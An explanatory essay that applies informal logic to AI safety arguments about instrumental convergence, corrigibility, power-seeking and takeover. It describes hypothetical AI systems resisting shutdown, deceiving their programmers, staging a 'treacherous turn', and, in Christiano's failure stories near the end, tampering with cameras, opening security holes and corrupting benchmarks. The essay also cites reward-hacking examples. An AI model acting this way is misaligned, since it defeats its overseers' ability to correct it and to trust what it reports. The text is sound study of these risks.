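# How informal arguments for AI safety claims are assessed

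## What informal arguments for AI safety claims are

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Several of its central claims concern machines more capable than any that exist, and researchers have supported those claims largely with informal arguments. An informal argument gives reasons for a conclusion in ordinary language, without a full derivation in a formal system such as mathematical logic. Lawyers, doctors and columnists argue this way every day. The study of such reasoning is called informal logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, its two main tasks are extracting an argument from the talk or text in which it occurs and judging how strong the argument is.

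### Two claims and where they come from

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, and a final goal is one it pursues for its own sake. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave an early statement of the thesis in *The Basic AI Drives*. He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The standard illustration is a robot built to play chess. In the transcript of a conference talk from the same year, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he predicted that such a robot, unless someone designs it very carefully, will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources. The goal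 of playing chess is not hostile to anyone, but these actions would help the robot achieve it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In his version, many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because these would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, since not filing would cause trouble that interferes with their other goals, but they don't feel a drive to file.

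The other claim is that corrigibility is hard to achieve. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept or assist correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term to the research literature in *Corrigibility* (2015). Their worry starts from instrumental convergence. For almost any utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is, an agent that maximizes the function can expect a higher score if it keeps running and nobody rewrites the function. It therefore has a reason to prevent shutdown and rewriting, if necessary by deceiving its programmers. Adding a penalty for deception does not obviously help, because the agent then has a reason to look for ways of influencing the programmers that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues listed what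 a satisfactory design would have to do, tried several utility functions for an agent with a shutdown button, and found none that met every requirement. They proved results about particular designs, but the broader judgement that a good design is hard to find rests on the failure of the attempts so far and on argument in prose.

### Why neither claim has a simple proof or test

Informal arguments are hard to prove partly because of their wording. Terms such as "sufficiently advanced", "a wide range of goals" and "resist" have no agreed definitions, and a mathematician has to define them before proving anything. Even "survival" is unclear for software. Bostrom noted that a program able to copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any particular copy, and that its survival might be better measured by whether its goal continues. Soares and colleagues wrote that they were not yet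 sure what corrigible behavior involves. Some researchers have chosen precise definitions and proved theorems about them, but someone must still argue in ordinary language that the definitions fit the machines people are worried about.

Experiments face a different difficulty. Soares and colleagues had in mind autonomous agents at or above human general intelligence, which they noted in 2015 "do not yet exist". Bostrom was mainly concerned with a hypothetical superintelligence far better than any human at reasoning about means and ends. Existing AI systems supply some evidence, and *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), cites work that looks for the predicted behavior in them. Applying a result from today's systems to more capable ones still requires an argument that it carries over.

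Finally, the failure that matters most might happen only once. An agent with the wrong goal could behave as its programmers wish until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". Until then, it would pass the same tests as a safe agent. Bales and colleagues add that people might discover the danger only after deployment, when it is too late to act. Engineers usually learn about rare failures by letting them happen repeatedly in a laboratory, but they can't do this if the first real failure leaves nobody able to run another trial. For reasons like these, Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments as aiming "at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof".

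### Validity, soundness and defeasible argument

Every argument has premises (the reasons offered), a conclusion, and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. Logicians call an argument valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates the difference with the argument that all toasters are made of gold and all things made of gold are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid, but it gives no support to its conclusion because its premises are false.

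It is easy to put the case for self-preservation into a valid form:

1. Every agent takes any step that would help it reach its goal.
2. Preventing its own shutdown would help a chess-playing agent reach its goal.
3. Therefore every chess-playing agent takes steps to prevent its own shutdown.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false. Agents overlook some useful steps, and others have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. Weakening the premise to "capable agents *generally* take such steps" makes it much easier to believe, but the argument is then no longer valid, since this particular agent could be an exception. Showing that an argument is unsound does not show that its conclusion is false.

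Most reasoning outside mathematics is defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls an argument defeasible when it is "rationally compelling but not deductively valid": true premises support the conclusion, but new information could remove that support. *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which someone believes that a wall is grey because it looks grey. The belief is justified even though the reasoning is defeasible. Unlike a deductively valid argument, a defeasible one can stop supporting its conclusion when a premise is added.

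Predictions are always defeasible, because a forecaster has to assume that no unknown factor will interfere. "This does not strictly prove the conclusion" is therefore a weak objection to an argument about future AI, since it applies equally to a weather forecast. Instead of soundness, many informal logicians require only that the premises be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to warrant believing it. Most of the disagreement over AI safety arguments is about whether the premises are sufficient.

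### Toulmin's parts of an argument

The division into premises and conclusion hides some differences in what the premises do. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a finer division, modeled on the way lawyers argue. In his example, the claim is that a man called Harry is a British subject. The grounds, which Toulmin called "data", are the facts that support the claim, in this case that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the general rule that connects the grounds to the claim, namely that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Because the rule has exceptions, the claim needs a qualifier such as "presumably". The exceptions, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners, make up the rebuttal.

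Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, states the self-preservation argument so briefly that it fits this scheme almost unchanged. He argues that if an agent's goal is to play good chess, and it will play no chess once somebody turns it off, then it should try to keep people from turning it off. The labels below fill in what the sentence leaves unstated.

| Part | In the self-preservation argument |
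|---|---|
| Claim | The chess agent will try to prevent its own shutdown. |
| Grounds | Its goal is to play good chess, and after shutdown it plays none. |
| Warrant | Capable agents generally do what they expect to serve their goals. |
| Qualifier | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | Unless its designers have counteracted the tendency, or resistance would cost it more chess than it saves. |

Omohundro's sentence ends with what the agent *should* do, while the conclusion in the earlier talk was that the robot *will* act strongly to prevent shutdown. Only the warrant connects the two, and the sentence leaves it out. A reader who finds the sentence obvious may have accepted the "should" and supplied the "will" without noticing.

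Toulmin's sixth part, the backing, supports the warrant. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that in Harry's case the backing is the statutes on nationality. Omohundro took the backing for the chess robot from economics. An agent that does not act as if it were maximizing some utility function is open to exploitation. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it can travel in circles forever, using time and energy without ending up better off by its own standards. A system able to improve itself would have reason to remove such faults. The strength of this reason is open to dispute. Bostrom, discussing a closely related argument about inconsistent probabilities, remarked that an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by leaving them inconsistent.

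### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A defeater is a consideration that removes an argument's support. Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the premises bear on the conclusion in the case at hand. If a wall looks red but a trustworthy friend says it is white, the friend's report is a rebutting defeater. If the only lamp in the room turns out to be red, that discovery is an undercutting defeater, because the wall may still be red but its appearance is no longer evidence that it is.

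Both kinds can arise in a dispute over the argument about the chess agent. Suppose engineers give the agent hundreds of opportunities to disable its off switch and it never takes one. The agent's record is a rebutting defeater because it supports the conclusion that the agent will accept shutdown, whether or not the reasoning from its goal is flawed. A defender of the original argument could answer that an agent waiting until it was strong enough to resist would produce the same record. That answer is an undercutting defeater because it challenges the engineers' inference from past to future behavior.

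Suppose instead that the engineers discover that the agent chooses its actions by imitating recordings of human players, and never works out what would serve the goal of good chess. This undercuts the argument, because the warrant covers only agents that act on their expectations about their goals. But it is not evidence that the agent won't resist being stopped, since the people in the recordings may well have fought to stay in the game.

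A critic can also deny the grounds. If copies of the agent are playing on other machines, switching off one of them does not end the chess. Bostrom makes this point about software that can copy itself. The right reply depends on the objection. Contrary evidence has to be weighed against the original argument, while an argument with a broken link has to be repaired or replaced.

Toulmin's "rebuttal" differs from Pollock's "rebutting defeater," despite the similar names. Toulmin meant circumstances in which the warrant loses its authority, and these often work as undercutting defeaters.

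### How quantifiers fix what would refute a claim

A counterexample is a case in which a claim fails. Whether it weakens the claim depends on the claim's quantifier, the word or phrase that specifies how many cases the claim covers or how likely they are.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| All advanced agents resist shutdown. | One advanced agent that does not |
| Most advanced agents resist shutdown. | A count or weighting of agents in which those that resist are not the majority |
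| Advanced agents resist shutdown by default. | Evidence that agents built without special precautions normally accept it |
| There is a serious chance that an advanced agent will resist shutdown. | Evidence that the probability is very low |

"By default" is the hardest of these to define. It resembles what linguists call a generic, as in "birds fly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the view that such a sentence can be true even if most birds do not fly, or if an accident has left every surviving bird flightless, because it describes what is normal for birds. Omohundro's definition of a drive is similar. The phrase "of any design" sounds universal, but "unless explicitly counteracted" allows exceptions, so a chess robot deliberately built to accept shutdown is not a counterexample.

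The original statements of the claim differ in how many agents they cover. In the talk, Omohundro's claim covered "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system". Bostrom introduced the convergence thesis with the phrase "almost any intelligent agent" but wrote only of "many intelligent agents" in the formal statement a few lines later. Soares and colleagues wrote "almost all such agents", where "such" restricts the claim to agents that maximize expected utility. Omohundro also gave a counterexample, an agent whose goal is to turn itself off, and Bales and colleagues mention the goal of doing nothing, for which extra resources are of little use. Either case refutes the claim that every possible goal gives an agent reason to survive and gather resources, but neither refutes Bostrom's formal statement.

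Weaker quantifiers make a claim easier to defend but less informative. Engineers who learn that many possible agents would resist shutdown still do not know whether the agent they are building is one of them. A claim about "most" agents or goals also depends on the set being counted. Soares and colleagues wrote of "most possible choices of utility functions", but developers do not pick utility functions at random. Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with the point that safety will depend on the goals that future systems actually develop, which human intentions, training methods and technical limits will all constrain. Those goals may not be typical of possible goals.

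## Writing out the premises

To write out an argument's premises, a reader finds the conclusion, sets aside the illustrations, and puts each remaining reason in a numbered list as a full sentence with its quantifier. If the conclusion does not follow from the list, the reader adds a premise that would make it follow and marks it as an addition. The list exposes a slip from "many agents" to "almost all agents" that is easy to miss in a paragraph.

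Near the end of *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that values nothing except calculating decimals of pi. It would often have reason to gather resources without limit and to remove threats to itself. It might cooperate with people for a time, but if it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, it would turn on us. Written out, the passage looks like this:

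1. The agent's only final goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as it can.
2. In some situations it would expect to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating.
3. (Added) The agent takes whichever option it expects to yield more decimals.
4. Therefore, in those situations, the agent would choose destroying humanity over cooperating.

The argument is now valid, but only because of premise 3, which Bostrom left unstated. Premise 1 describes a machine with one goal and no moral constraints, and none of the premises indicates how many real machines will resemble it. Bostrom concluded only that we cannot assume such a machine would leave people alone. A prediction about advanced AI in general has to rely on the broader thesis of instrumental convergence.

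### Three claims inside one thesis

Bostrom's formal statement of that thesis is a single sentence, and the word "implying" in the middle of it marks an inference. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claims on either side of the word, and adds a stronger claim that he thinks the case for catastrophe needs:

- **Goal realization:** certain means would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
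- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal realization is about what would be useful to an agent, and goal pursuit is about what the agent will do. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. To infer behavior from usefulness, we have to add the premise that the agent has no other goals that outweigh the gain. We also have to assume that future AI systems will have goals and work to achieve them. Some philosophers doubt this, but Thorstad grants it for the sake of argument.

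A person can satisfy goal pursuit for a lifetime without coming close to catastrophic goal pursuit, so the argument needs a further premise about degree to get from one to the other. Thorstad pursues money, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people pursue it in ways that seriously harm others, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Most people would probably fail if they tried, but Thorstad's point is that they also find the prospect unappealing.

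Many writers now use "instrumental convergence" to mean only goal realization. Bales and colleagues, for example, define it as the claim that certain subgoals are *useful* for a wide variety of final goals. A reader can accept that claim without having any view about what AI systems will do.

### Where the risk argument uses the thesis

Thorstad's target is an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), concentrated on power-seeking in particular rather than on misalignment in general. An AI system is misaligned, roughly, if it has goals that people do not want it to have. In the version that Thorstad takes from a later paper by Carlsmith, the argument runs as follows. By 2070:

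1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

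Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. If power helps with nearly every useful goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives an agent no reason to seek power, and an agent with the wrong goal will probably have such a reason. But premises 5 and 6 concern the loss of everything, which a tendency to seek a little power would not cause. Thorstad therefore holds that the argument depends on catastrophic goal pursuit.

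### The argument from misalignment

Bank robbery is a human example, and a defender of the risk argument can answer that scruples are exactly what a badly built AI would lack. Thorstad calls this answer the argument from misalignment. He finds it in Carlsmith, in the philosopher Leonard Dung, and in a chapter by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales:

1. Humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents.
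2. Misaligned agents would be likely to pursue certain means so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.
3. Therefore, catastrophic goal pursuit is true.

Thorstad's main objection is that each premise is plausible only on a different reading of "misaligned". A system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would have an undesirable goal, so it would be misaligned. It would not be surprising if developers deployed many systems with flaws that small, but nobody expects such systems to overthrow anyone. Premise 2 is plausible only for agents with much worse goals, such as agents that care far too little about whether humans lose power, or that value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh the harm. If "misaligned" means having goals that bad, premise 1 is a bold prediction that needs evidence.

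The usual evidence comes from two kinds of training failure. In reward misspecification, developers accidentally reward the wrong behavior. Thorstad cites an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and lost reward for every dry tomato it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Bales and colleagues mention a boat-racing system that steered in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that works well in training and badly elsewhere. One agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

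Thorstad accepts that such failures will continue and that some will escape detection, but he denies that they show misalignment on the scale premise 2 requires. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, and he expects misgeneralization to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He also does not think an advanced system would follow an instruction as blindly as the machine imagined by computer scientist Stuart Russell, which gives everyone tumors to find a cancer cure quickly. Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumors to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

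That conversation is good evidence that a language model can understand why the plan is wrong, but much weaker evidence about what a powerful agent would do. A system that wanted to disempower humanity would have strong reason to give the same answer, and Thorstad himself notes, when discussing detection, that revealing its plans would not help such a system. Intelligent people have also threatened large parts of humanity, as Bales and colleagues point out in reply to philosophers who expect a highly intelligent AI to reason its way to decent goals. These points undercut Thorstad's optimism, but evidence that severe misalignment is likely is still missing.

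The most effective reply concerns the quantifier. Carlsmith's premise 4 is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways, while catastrophic goal pursuit is about a wide range of agents. One sufficiently powerful agent might be enough. Suppose that developers train 1,000 agents independently and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of being severely misaligned. The probability that at least one of them is severely misaligned is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. (A thousand copies of one model would not be independent in this way, and would probably be safe or unsafe together.)

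Weakening the claim to "some agents" makes other premises harder to defend. If only a few agents seek power, premise 5 needs more support, because those few have to defeat the people and the other AI systems that oppose them. The existence of a few bad agents also does not establish premise 3, which compares the difficulty of building two kinds of agent. Thorstad has therefore shown that usefulness alone is not enough to establish catastrophe, even when combined with small failures in training. He has not refuted an argument that starts from a few severely misaligned agents and gives separate reasons to think they would win.

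### A word that changes its meaning

The two readings of "misaligned" are an example of equivocation, in which a word has one meaning in one premise and another meaning elsewhere. "Power" causes the same trouble. Adam Bales, who co-wrote the 2024 survey as well as the chapter with Ngo, examines it on his own in a separate paper. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, considers a simple argument:

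1. AI systems will gain power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
3. Therefore AI systems will disempower others, and humans will probably be among them.

Premise 1 rests on instrumental convergence, which concerns what Bales calls power-to, the ability to get things done. Premise 2 is false of power-to. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients can do more too. Premise 2 is plausible for power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not do, though Bales makes an exception for legitimate power, such as a good basketball coach's power over a team that has agreed to the coaching. If we write "power-to" in Premise 1 and "power-over" in Premise 2, the argument is plainly invalid.

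Bales then tries to repair it. AI systems might seek power over people in order to use their labor or to stop them from interfering. This works only if the systems are strong enough to control us but weak enough to gain something from doing so, and the case is clearest if force serves them better than trade. But force is risky, since people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled and might find allies among the others. Alternatively, AI systems might gather so many resources that too little remains for humans. They could do this without any interest in controlling people, but they would need goals of enormous scope, such as making as much money as possible with no limit of time or place. A system whose goal is to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute would have little use for so many resources.

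"Disempowerment" is ambiguous too. Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build good lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilization. Disenfranchisement can happen without incapacitation. If AI systems settled the rest of the Milky Way and left us the Earth, humans might live well while having almost no say in civilization as a whole. Bales leaves open whether that should count as disempowerment. The choice of meaning matters for Carlsmith's argument because premise 5 is easier to believe if disenfranchisement is enough, while premise 6 is easier to believe if people also lose the means to live decent lives. The argument has to use the same meaning in both premises.

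Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are vastly more capable than humans and have unbounded goals, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

### An undefined relation

An argument can also keep all its words fixed and still leave an important one undefined. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, restates Bostrom's reasoning in this way:

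1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. Therefore, almost whatever its goals are, a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

The argument is valid, and most philosophers accept premise 1. Premise 2 depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, and Bostrom's phrase about increasing the chances of a goal suggests he meant this. But "more likely" requires a comparison, and philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to choose one.

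Suppose we compare the chance of success after an action with the chance just before it. Sharadin's example is an academic named Artie who wants tenure and may publish regularly, sporadically or never.

| Plan | Chance that Artie adopts it | Chance of tenure if so |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Publish sporadically | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Never publish | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Before Artie decides, the chance of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.911. Sporadic publishing gives a chance of 0.75, so by this test it works against tenure. That is absurd, because 0.75 is far higher than the chance from never publishing. Comparing an action with doing nothing, or with not doing that action, leads to similar problems in other cases.

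Sharadin solves this by naming the alternative. Doing A *rather than B* promotes a goal if success is more likely given A than given B. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure when the alternative is never publishing, but not when the alternative is publishing regularly. The same change makes premise 2 much less alarming. Sharadin illustrates this with a man called Brett who, whatever he wants, has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. This is probably true, since eating poison would prevent him from achieving most goals, but it is no reason to avoid Brett unless those are likely to be his only options.

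How we should assess premise 2 therefore depends on what an AI would do instead of acquiring extreme resources. If the alternative is acquiring nothing, the premise is plausible and fairly harmless, because a capable agent will rarely have to choose between extreme resources and none. If the alternative is acquiring a moderate amount, a reason to prefer the extreme amount would be alarming, but Sharadin argues that many goals provide no such reason. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

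Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the world the goal describes. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes that goal each time it counts another grain. Owning more matter and energy does not in itself bring the world closer to a finished count, so this account gives premise 2 even less support.

Bostrom had anticipated something like the gum example. In a footnote of the 2012 paper, he considered an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and suggested that it could keep using resources to check its count, since each check would make success slightly more certain. He added the condition that the agent has nothing better to do and that using the extra resources has no relevant downside for it. Sharadin's reply to a related worry, about goals with no natural end such as calculating pi, casts doubt on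 that condition. A fortune may be useful to have but difficult and risky to pursue, so an agent may do better by aiming lower. How much this reassures us depends on how easily and safely an advanced AI could acquire resources, which we can't learn from a definition of "promote".

Sharadin's critique is about whether agents have a reason to prefer extreme resources to moderate ones, so it applies before Thorstad's objection arises. If Sharadin is right, many agents would have no such reason. Even if they do have one, it might be too weak to outweigh their other goals.

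### The same treatment for sceptical arguments

People who dismiss the risk also rely on informal arguments, often in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote out three of them. One draws on the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a doomsday computer was not to build one, and on Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who expected people to notice the danger and turn the computers off. In condensed form:

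1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would pass several checkpoints. They would decide whether to build it, for example, and whether to let it run a fully automated economy or control weapons.
2. At each checkpoint, people would have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore people can prevent the threat by deciding well.

Taking comfort from this conclusion means assuming that people will intervene because they can. Thorstad objected to the same step from "can" to "will" in the case for alarm, where the usefulness of a means was treated as a prediction that it would be used. Swoboda and colleagues give reasons to doubt that people would act. New abilities in AI models have surprised their developers, so nobody may recognize the dangerous system in time, and competition gives companies an incentive to play down the danger. No leading laboratory joined the six-month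 pause in AI development that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in a 2023 open letter.

Swoboda and colleagues are also doubtful about checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. They reply that it would foresee attempts to shut it down and prepare by copying itself to other machines or breaking into critical systems. A superintelligence is by definition far better than humans at planning and persuasion, but that does not mean it would want to resist shutdown strongly enough to do these things. The sceptics had granted only that its goals might conflict with ours. Resisting shutdown in these ways is a form of goal pursuit, so the argument needs the premises that Thorstad asked for.

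In another sceptical argument, "human frailty" has the role that "power" had earlier. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so we should work on those failings and need not devote much effort to studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a counterexample in which researchers work separately and none of them behaves badly, but their results are dangerous in combination. A sceptic can reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But if every harm from technology counts as human frailty, the premise is trivially true and gives no guidance about what to work on. We might have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings are dangerous.

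The third argument is that talk of extinction distracts attention from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Written out, it depends partly on the claim that this talk increases hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. They also cite recent laws and continued funding for AI ethics groups as signs that present harms still receive attention. They concede that there may be some trade-offs between the two concerns.

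### The principle of charity

Every list of premises in this section is someone's reconstruction, and a critic who writes the premises can make them easy to refute. The usual safeguard is the principle of charity, which requires a critic to choose the strongest version of an argument that is faithful to what its author wrote. A critic can violate it by choosing a weaker version than the text allows or by adding improvements the author didn't make.

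One mistake is to attack a version of an argument that nobody holds. An agent that wants to switch itself off would not refute Bostrom, because his thesis allows such exceptions, and Sharadin explicitly declines to argue this way. Swoboda and colleagues run a greater risk of making this mistake. They state that they did not aim for exact fidelity to individual critics, and their argument about checkpoints combines remarks by several people who may not accept all of it. They add that Schmidt himself later expressed concern about existential risk. Their objections count against a common line of thought, but anyone who wants to refute Pinker in particular still has to read his work.

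The other failure is to repair an argument silently. If a reader replaces Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" with "the goals that AI companies are likely to train into their systems", the new argument may well be better, since it concerns machines that people will build. But Bostrom's reasons were meant to hold whatever the agent's goals were, and they provide no evidence about the aims of companies. A reader who makes the change without noticing will credit Bostrom with support that he never gave. Sharadin rejects a similar repair because it is incompatible with Bostrom's argument, which is fair as a reading of Bostrom but does not refute the repaired argument.

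A critic can avoid both failures by announcing every change. Carlsmith made each premise conditional on the ones before it. Thorstad drops these conditions but says so in a footnote, so a reader can put them back. The change matters because someone who doubts that powerful AI agents will exist by 2070 can still accept that *if* they exist and are misaligned, some will seek power. In Thorstad's version, that person has to doubt premise 4 as well as premise 1, and so may count one doubt twice.

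## Searching for counterexamples

After listing an argument's premises, a critic can look for a case in which all of them are true but the conclusion is false, or in which one premise fails. Some cases are easy to think of, such as an agent whose goal is to switch itself off. When no such case comes to mind, AI safety researchers often write a detailed story in which a safety proposal goes wrong, or look for another argument with the same form and a false conclusion. These stories and parallel arguments also need testing because they can be faulty.

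### The builder-breaker method

In *My research methodology*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) described how he looks for ways to train AI systems that will not strategically deceive people and resist correction. He alternates between thinking of a training method that might work and a plausible story about how it fails. He wants a method for which nobody can tell such a story, so a single plausible story rules a method out. A method also fails if it is uncompetitive, meaning so costly or limiting that developers would have a strong incentive to use something less safe.

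Later that year, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, presented the method as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes how it might fail. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. The danger is a plan that loses the diamond but leaves a convincing picture of it on camera. Since the predictor can forecast the picture only by taking the tampering into account, the researchers want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor knows. A round of the game goes like this:

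1. The builder proposes a training method. For example, train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to know the right answers, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.
2. The breaker proposes a test case. Suppose the predictor represents the world as matter at particular positions, while people think in terms of diamonds and robbers.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the training should produce in this case, which translates the predictor's knowledge into human concepts.
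4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. This one works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two reporters give identical answers in training, but when a plan fools the camera, the bad one says that the diamond is safe.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, if necessary by asking for more detail and finding a contradiction in it.

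If the builder succeeds in step 5, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new method. In the next round, the builder suggests having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws, and the operator exploits flaw 9 while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer gives wrong answers in training, so training should eliminate it. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a person thorough enough to check all hundred flaws. This reporter does well in training but would miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

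Christiano and colleagues also limit which counterexamples the breaker may use. In each one, the AI must understand the question, give a clearly wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong. The breaker may use a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, but not someone who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond is still there.

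The Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, then opened the game to outsiders. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), it awarded between $1,000 and $5,000 to each of four existing proposals, published counterexamples to them, and required new entries to address those counterexamples. Some proposals relied on experiments to reveal tampering. The center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a case in which the sensors that record the experiment are also compromised.

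### Three failure stories

Christiano illustrated the method with three of his own attempts. In the first, which uses human feedback, an AI learns to predict camera footage from its actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways that people cannot see, and the AI could use this influence to make the cameras show a fictional future that looks better than any real one. A search for highly rated videos would find such a plan.

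To test the story, Christiano added details. The AI might change configuration files in a way that creates a security hole, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If its task were to design a computing cluster, it might corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. None of these details contradicted anything he knew about the world. He thought such a failure was fairly likely to happen eventually but far from certain, and for his purposes that was enough to reject the method.

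The second proposal, iterated amplification, gives the human raters AI assistants that can point out consequences they missed. For this story, Christiano supposed that an AI learns how the physical world works from a huge amount of video. It is trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting model also predicts events off screen, such as what code a computer is running. But the search that produced the model was too complex to divide into pieces that assistants could repeat or check. Developers who refuse to trust the model lose a valuable tool. If they do trust it, the AI may again find a plan that corrupts the cameras, and the assistants cannot access the off-screen facts that would reveal this.

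Imitative generalization is meant to solve that problem. Instead of accepting whatever model gradient descent finds, developers search for one that people can understand, that seems plausible to them, and that lets them predict the same videos. Christiano's first story against it had these steps:

1. The AI models the world at the level of atoms, and predicts people's behavior by simulating the atoms they are made of.
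2. It reads the video data directly from the simulated computer that stores it.
3. A model that lets people predict the video therefore has to include the facts about atoms.
4. Further facts, about how atoms relate to the things people care about, make the model more complicated without improving its predictions. The search has no reason to include them.

People would end up with a model that predicts the video but does not help them tell whether the camera is lying.

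This story turned out to be inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and no computer can simulate itself in full physical detail. But in a weaker version that avoids this contradiction, the AI uses shortcuts for some parts of the world, and those shortcuts could still be written in concepts that are finer-grained than ours or alien to us. Steps 3 and 4 then cause the same problem, so Christiano went back to improving or replacing the method. The failure didn't depend on simulating everything in full detail. This is why a builder who finds a contradiction should also check whether the breaker's story still works without the contradictory part.

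### How plausible a failure has to be

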